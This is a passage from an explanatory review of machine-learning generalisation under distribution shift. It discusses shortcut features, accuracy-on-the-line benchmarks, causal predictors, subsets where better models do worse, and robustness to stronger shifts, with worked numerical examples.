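Their theory for linear classifiers explains why. To memorise a wrong label, a classifier needs features that distinguish that example from its neighbours, and these are mostly nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Suppose the classifier uses k of them, each with a weight of magnitude between τ and M. The new environment shifts these features by random amounts with spread σ, and on average the shift works against the classifier with strength γ.

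1. The average effect on the classifier's output is at least kτγ in the wrong direction, so it grows in proportion to k.
2. The random part of the effect grows only in proportion to √k.
3. If C is the largest output for any example that the classifier labels positive, and kτγ is greater than C, then the shift turns such an example negative with probability at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = (kτγ − C)²/(2kσ²M²).

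With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, the bound is 46% for 20 nuisance features and 94% for 40. Each feature does little harm alone, and the harm may not be visible in distribution.

More data can make this worse, because a larger training set with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. In simulations, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets always raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered held-out accuracy when labels were noisy. On CIFAR-10.2, by contrast, extra data moved models up the line.

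The satellite experiment used an artificially strengthened shortcut and a label-noise rate of 0.5, far above what a careful developer would accept. It shows that the line's slope can reverse, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary projects. Given this result, developers can check the error rate of their labels and whether the model has fitted all of them.

Models trained on preference data for AI systems can learn shortcuts that no experimenter planted. A reward model scores a system's answers in place of human judges, and a multimodal one scores answers about images. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that multimodal reward models learned shortcuts from the text alone, which gave them high accuracy on fresh examples from the training distribution and poor accuracy outside it. A training method aimed at those shortcuts raised average accuracy over six held-out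 settings from 68.1% to 78.5%, a large gain. This result compares training methods, so it does not establish that held-out accuracy falls as training-distribution accuracy rises across many models.

### Models that use only causes

If models fail in new environments because they rely on shortcuts, removing every feature that might be a shortcut seems sensible. One popular version of this idea keeps only the causes of the label, on the grounds that causes work the same way everywhere. For example, smoking should raise the risk of lung cancer in every hospital, so this approach would keep it as a feature and remove the typeface on the scan, which should not affect the risk.

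In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables with named features, so the researchers could pick out those with a causal influence on the outcome. Each dataset covers several domains, which let them train in one and test in another.

In all 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt found that models using all the features were more accurate than models using only causal ones, both in the training domain and in the new one. The drop in accuracy between domains was also no smaller for the causal models. This second result is more damaging to the case for causal models, because models with fewer features are often less accurate, and a defender could accept that in exchange for a smaller drop.

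Nastl and Hardt report that recent causal learning methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data either failed to run or selected features that performed no better than those Nastl and Hardt had chosen. Their findings also held when they allowed for mistakes in deciding which features were causal.

The result is strong evidence against advising developers with tabular data to discard every feature that isn't a cause of the outcome. It is weaker evidence against the view that stable features transfer better, because the stable features and the causes are not always the same. A fever, for example, is an effect of an infection but may predict it equally well in every hospital. A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), makes this objection using the same study. Several of the causal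 features had a relation to the outcome that changed between domains, while some non-causal features had a stable one. Nastl and Hardt had not checked for stability before choosing their features. If the reply is right, the experiment shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold in these data, but not what would happen if they did.

The comparison also depends on how much the domains differ. Removing a shortcut, such as colour in Colored MNIST, improves accuracy only where the shortcut has become less reliable than the stable feature. If the shifts in all 16 tasks are milder than that, a model with all the features should do best on every task, as it did.

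### Do popular benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think that mild shifts are the whole explanation for the rising lines. Their argument has four steps:

1. A harmful shortcut raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers held-out accuracy.
2. If a benchmark's held-out data make shortcuts harmful, models that gain in distribution by using them should lose in the held-out environment. The benchmark should therefore not show a strong rising line.
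3. Most popular benchmarks do show one, and plain ERM often has the highest held-out accuracy on them.
4. Most popular benchmarks therefore do not make shortcuts harmful, and a good score on them is no evidence that a model resists shortcuts.

They call such benchmarks misspecified. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that a benchmark is misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the held-out data.

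#### The condition

Step 2 is based on a theorem that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one of these conditions in words. In the held-out data, either the correlation between the shortcut and the label must reverse, or the shortcut's signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

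A small example turns "weak enough" into a number. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature and a shortcut each equal the label plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, so the best rule in training adds the two and predicts the sign of the sum. In the held-out environment, the core feature is unchanged, but the shortcut is now r times the label plus the same noise. Then

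- the held-out accuracy of the core feature alone is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84
- the held-out accuracy of the sum is Φ((1 + r)/√2).

The shift exposes the shortcut when the sum does worse than the core feature alone, which happens when r is below √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

| Strength of the shortcut in the held-out environment (r) | Core feature and shortcut | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.92 | 0.84 |
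| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The shortcut has to lose almost 60% of its strength, but it does not have to reverse. If its strength stays the same and its noise grows instead, the standard deviation of the noise has to rise by a factor of more than √3. A new hospital where the shortcut is only somewhat less reliable does not meet the condition, and the model that uses the shortcut is better there.

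The example also reproduces the peak that Teney and colleagues saw on Camelyon17. At r = 0.41, held-out accuracy rises from 0.84 for a model that ignores the shortcut to 0.86 for one that gives it a little weight, then falls back to 0.84 at the weight that is best in training.

#### How much the line reveals

The argument's weak point is its use of the line as a test, because the line depends on the models as well as the benchmark. Suppose the shortcut in the example reverses completely, and three networks extract the core feature with strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Each network combines its two features in the way that is best in training.

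| Strength of the core feature | In-distribution accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Held-out accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.500 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.987 | 0.910 | 0.977 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Held-out accuracy rises with training accuracy, and on the probit scale the points lie close to a straight line, even though the shortcut is as harmful as it could be and every network would do better without it. The line falls only if the models differ more in how much they use the shortcut than in how good they are at the task. Models ranging from logistic regression to the latest transformer differ enormously in how good they are. A benchmark with a rising line may therefore still be able to expose shortcuts, and discarding every such benchmark could discard some useful ones.

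The absence of a line does not prove that models use a shortcut either. The scatter on Camelyon17 may come partly from test patches that resemble one another, which would produce scatter with or without a shortcut. A more direct check is to train a model that cannot use the suspected shortcut and see whether its held-out accuracy goes up. The last two columns of the table show this comparison, which does not depend on the choice of other models.

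#### Which benchmarks to use

Salaudeen and colleagues found that only a few leading datasets met their standard. According to Stanford HAI, their main advice is to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. Camelyon17 and Waterbirds are reasonable candidates, based on evidence from Teney and colleagues. Salaudeen and colleagues also advise against averaging results over datasets, because many uninformative datasets would obscure the results from a few informative ones, and against selecting models using tests that do not resemble the intended use.

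For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events that change a shortcut without changing the task. Their example is a pandemic, which can change which patients arrive at a hospital and how staff take their X-rays, but not what a broken rib looks like.

Stanford HAI describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung in images where many of the affected patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on new images from the same collection but could miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Text has similar problems. The same team applied its test to Civil Comments, a collection of two million comments from news sites, and concluded that developers should evaluate language models for shortcuts too.

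### Are harmful shortcuts rare?

A simpler possible explanation for the rising lines is that the benchmarks are sound and shortcuts seldom become harmful outside the laboratory. The satellite images and wildlife camera photos come from real applications, and the benchmark designers chose them because models lost accuracy on them. If harmful shortcuts were common, a search for difficult shifts should have found more of them. Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks also support this explanation.

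Both sides can accept all the plots, and they agree that most benchmarks contain mild shifts. They disagree about whether the shifts will be equally mild where people use the models. More plots of the same benchmarks would not settle this, and neither would more examples of failure. Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse from mistakes that a leading model had made, and the best of the existing models they tested scored only 37.9% on it. This shows that natural-looking shortcuts can defeat strong models, but not how common those shortcuts are, because Yang and colleagues deliberately searched for them.

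Counting how often shortcuts do harm in real deployments would be more conclusive. Researchers could sample deployments before seeing any scores, and in each one compare a model that uses every feature with a model restricted to features whose relation to the label was stable across the training environments. If harmful shortcuts are rare, the model that uses every feature should be more accurate in almost every deployment. If the benchmarks are unrepresentative, it should be less accurate in a noticeable share of deployments, especially where something has changed how the data are generated, such as a new scanner, a new treatment or a pandemic.

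Existing data cannot rule out losses in a noticeable share of deployments. Even if Nastl and Hardt's tasks were a random sample of deployments and their causal features had all been stable, 16 wins out of 16 would be compatible with a loss rate of up to 17%, by the calculation used earlier for hospitals. A company that recommends products may tolerate a 17% chance of having picked the worse model, but for a hospital that relies on the model to find collapsed lungs, that chance would justify testing for the chest tube directly.

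The count would also have to include subsets within each deployment. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that held-out accuracy can rise with training accuracy across models on a whole test set but fall as training accuracy rises on some subsets of it.

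## What one held-out average leaves out

A held-out hospital's score is an average over its patients, so reporting the worst hospital's score instead of the mean over hospitals still averages over patients. Developers also use the score to judge how well a model will do at other new hospitals and under larger changes of the same kind, but it may not be a reliable guide to either.

### How OODSelect works

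In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues investigate whether models with higher in-distribution accuracy can have higher average out-of-distribution accuracy but do worse on a large subset of the out-of-distribution examples. The invented table below shows how this can happen. A 1 means the model classified the image correctly.

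| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Images 1 to 6 | Accuracy, all six | Accuracy, images 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.70 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| G | 0.80 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.90 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The best model in distribution is also the best on the six held-out images, but it is the worst on the last two. OODSelect searches for such subsets in real data:

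1. Train N models on the same training environments and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Test every model on all d held-out examples. Record the results in a matrix Z, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i is right about example j and 0 otherwise.
3. Fix a subset size S. A selection vector s has a 1 for each chosen example and a 0 for the rest, so model i's accuracy on the subset is (1/S) Σ Zᵢⱼsⱼ.
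4. Find the s that minimises the correlation, across models, between in-distribution accuracy and subset accuracy, with both on the probit scale.

Nobody could try every subset of 1,000 images out of 6,000. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore relax the problem by letting each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, and minimise

correlation + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. Because the weights can now change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them all at once, and they tend to end up near 0 or 1. The result is not guaranteed to be the most strongly reversed subset.

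Salaudeen and colleagues also split the models at random. They use 60% to choose the subset, 20% to compare versions of the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlation they report.

### What the search found

The Terra Incognita experiment used 2,980 models trained on photographs from three wildlife-camera sites, with a fourth site held out. Across these models, the correlation between in-distribution and held-out accuracy was 0.89 over all 6,122 images from the fourth site and −0.77 over a chosen subset of 1,000. In the examples given, images in the subset show partly hidden bobcats or come from an infrared camera, while those left out show bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, as in the training data.

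The subset that made up the largest share of its held-out data came from chest X-rays. The 1,800 models were trained on four public collections to classify whether an image showed any abnormality, and the held-out images came from a single institution. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 held-out images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. The same paper gives a second estimate, −0.46, which the table below uses.

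Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest reversed subset they found in each case. The last column gives Spearman's correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

| Held-out data | Share of examples in the subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Spearman's correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
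| Civil Comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

On PACS, the correlation reversed on only 250 of the 3,929 sketches, and Spearman's correlation was positive even on those. It was also positive for hospital 5, so a minority of models with extreme scores probably produced the −0.62 there. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not explain their results. That is right for the X-rays, where both correlations were below −0.8 on a slightly smaller subset of 50,000, but doubtful for PACS and hospital 5.

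### Would a search always find something?

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a reversed subset need not exist, in response to the objection that 71,433 images have so many subsets that a search could find almost any pattern. They changed neither the models nor the in-distribution scores, so a large reversed subset requires many examples on which the better models tend to do worse. The same search found very little in PACS, which supports their argument.

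The split between models also answers part of the objection. If whether a model gets an image right were pure chance, the search could still find images on which the better models happened to do worse, but the pattern would disappear in models the search had not used. On the X-rays the pattern remained, although more weakly, even when the two sets of models came from different architecture families.

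Two controls compare OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing the same number of X-rays:

| Subset size | OODSelect | Random images | Images that models most often got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The random subsets show that using fewer images does not cause the reversal. The last column is meant to rule out general difficulty as the cause, and the comparison is more convincing at 50,000 images than at 1,000. The test is weak at 1,000 images because the correlation of exactly zero probably means that every model got all of them wrong, which leaves no differences between models to correlate.

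Neither control tests whether the pattern extends to new images. Salaudeen and colleagues split the models but not the images, so the reversal holds for new models on the same X-rays. To claim that the reversal affects a type of patient, someone would have to describe the type using half of the images and check the description on the other half.

The controls also do not establish that the new environment caused the reversal. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) had already found individual images on which better models do worse, including many in ordinary test sets from the same source as the training data. One is labelled "Dalmatian" but also contains a football. Only the better models detect the ball, which makes them less likely to predict "Dalmatian". Kaplun and colleagues attribute some, but not all, of these cases to ambiguous or wrong labels. Running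 OODSelect on fresh images from the training environments would show how much reversal occurs without any shift.

On 1,000 images selected from CINIC-10, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 20. *Accuracy on the Line* found a strong positive linear relationship between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on CINIC-10 as a whole, so such a relationship can hold even when the trend is steeply reversed on some of the images.

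Wrong labels could also produce the X-ray result, because a better model's answers match wrong labels less often. A further test by Salaudeen and colleagues counts against this explanation. In vision-language models that they had not trained on any of these X-rays, accuracy on the training collections and accuracy on the selected images had a correlation of 0.94. If most of the selected labels were wrong, the better models should have done worse on those images. The test is less informative if the models were so poor at reading X-rays that their scores mainly reflected a bias towards one answer.

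### Which patients, and how much worse

For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues could compare the selection with clinical records. They report that models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. The selected images also differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race. The share with no abnormality was almost the same (39% compared with 38%), so a change in how common the two answers were does not explain the reversal.

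The evidence for the clinical pattern is mainly that some conditions were more common in the subset. The label "Pleural Other", for example, rose from 61% to 68%. These percentages cannot be shares of all the images, since 39% of the selected ones showed no abnormality, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. A more direct test would check whether accuracy on all patients with a pleural condition, including those the search left out, falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. This would also answer the objection about searching, because a doctor could define the group without seeing any model's results.

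When the correlation on a reversed subset is −0.3, the model with the best in-distribution accuracy need not be close to the worst on that subset, because in-distribution accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation in subset accuracy. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. Those percentages correspond to the sizes of the PACS and X-ray subsets in the table, not to the model's rank on them.

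A strong negative correlation can also come from a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a subset has 50,000 images, and every model gets the same 45,000 right. On the other 5,000, accuracy falls from 60% for the weakest model to 40% for the best. Accuracy on the whole subset then falls only from 96% to 94%, but the correlation can still be −1, because the images that every model gets right don't affect it. Reporting the fall in accuracy beside the correlation would show how much less accurate the better model is for patients in the subset.

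The preprint's abstract describes the rising line as "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, while Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference abstract that it "can be" one. The evidence supports "can be". However often this happens, a developer can report accuracy separately for medically important groups within each held-out hospital.

### From one held-out set to another

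A model that does well for every group at one new hospital could still fail at the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether success on one held-out dataset predicts success on another. They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI. They then tested each model on the other dataset and six more.

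The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest model in each family after training on SNLI. Guessing scores 50%.

| Test data | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

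A developer whose only held-out set was MNLI would see two good models and might choose OPT. On PAWS, whose designers scrambled word order to create misleading sentence pairs, OPT does no better than guessing and OLMo2 scores 20 points higher. On SciTail, which comes from science exams, OPT leads by 16 points. Over all seven held-out sets, OPT averages 63.9% and OLMo2 averages 70.2%.

Comparing models in this way mixes several causes, because a larger model or one with higher in-distribution accuracy may do better everywhere. Boglioni and colleagues therefore compared checkpoints of the same model during fine-tuning and removed the effect of in-distribution accuracy:

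1. At each checkpoint t, record the in-distribution score and the score on every held-out set.
2. For each held-out set d, fit a curve f_d that predicts the held-out score from the in-distribution score.
3. Calculate the residual, which is the actual held-out score minus the predicted one.
4. Correlate the residuals for one held-out set with those for another. The result is a partial correlation.

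Suppose checkpoints with an in-distribution accuracy of 80% usually score 70% on one held-out set and 60% on another. If one of them scores 74% and 57%, its residuals are +4 and −3 points. If most checkpoints have residuals of opposite sign, the partial correlation is negative. The ordinary correlation could still be positive, because both held-out scores tend to rise during training.

Accuracy on one held-out set did not reliably predict accuracy on another after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. The partial correlation between the same two held-out sets could be positive for one model and negative for another. The correlations were not consistently stronger in larger models, and the choice of training dataset made little difference.

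Some of this inconsistency could be noise. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run are similar, so slow drifts in two scores can produce a strong correlation of either sign by chance, and each setting had only three runs. The study covers a single task, and it is unknown whether the models had seen the test data in pretraining. The accuracy table does not depend on the partial correlations, and its 20-point reversals are enough to show that accuracy on one held-out set can poorly predict accuracy on another.

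### Stronger shifts of the same kind

The next hospital may differ from the training hospitals in the same way as the held-out one, but by more. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, studied this with handwritten digits. They added random noise in ten equal steps and trained networks on clean digits and on digits with the lowest level of noise. For each training method, they took the three networks out of 20 that did best at noise level 4 and tested them at higher levels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. SD, CAD and Mixup are meant to improve on ERM in new environments.

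| Network and method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, SD | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |

At level 4, the two methods in each pair are within a point of each other. At level 6, they are 22 points apart on ResNet-50 and 11 points apart on the small network, where the method that was slightly behind is now ahead. The ResNet-50 gap is less certain because the three ERM networks had a standard deviation of 14.6 points at level 6. The small networks varied much less.

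Models with equal scores can rely on different features. Li and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of a digit influenced the networks. The ERM network relied on small local details and the CAD network more on the overall shape. Both kinds of feature work on clean digits, but noise destroys small details first. Accuracy can therefore stay high until there is enough noise to stop a model's main features from working, and that amount differs between models.

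#### Adding a curve to the plot

Plotting accuracy against the degree of shift shows where this happens. In an invented example, two models have accuracies of Φ(3 − t) and Φ(2.5 − t/2), where t is the degree of shift, so both accuracies fall linearly with t on the probit scale.

| Degree of shift (t) | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (training environments) | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| 1 (held-out hospital) | 0.977 | 0.977 |
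| 2 | 0.841 | 0.933 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.841 |

J and K are almost at the same point on the usual plot. The curves show that J's accuracy drops below 0.80 at a shift of about 2.2 and K's at about 3.3, so K tolerates a shift about 50% larger. A developer who expects conditions to get worse should choose K, even though J is slightly better in the training environments. The earlier table of how often colour agrees with the label gives a similar pair of curves for Colored MNIST.

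Testing only at the strongest shift would not be enough either. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* also describes networks trained on both clean and strongly shifted images. With noisy digits, these networks handled the noise levels in between. With rotated digits, training on large rotations did not guarantee good results on smaller ones and could even make them worse. With photographs altered to simulate low light, training on the darkest images lowered accuracy under milder shifts and on clean photographs.

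Pretraining did not remove the problem. On clean digits, CLIP networks with a newly trained last layer were about as accurate as networks trained from scratch, but noise lowered their accuracy much more, and on one architecture the gap between the two grew by more than 40 points. On rotated digits, the CLIP networks were slightly less accurate for small rotations and much more accurate for large ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noise of this kind was rare in CLIP's training images. If so, a developer cannot assume that the curve for one kind of shift will resemble the curve for another.

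*CNS-Bench* (2025) gives similar results with more realistic tests. It evaluated more than 40 image classifiers on 14 changes of style and weather, such as snow, at five levels of severity, and found that their ranking could change with the severity.

A developer drawing a curve for a medical model needs a change that can be made in steps, such as lowering the resolution of X-rays or adding noise to them. The steps only have to be in order of severity, so the developer does not need to measure an exact distance between hospitals. But a real hospital may differ in its scanners, patients and labelling rules at once, and a curve for image noise covers only one of those differences.
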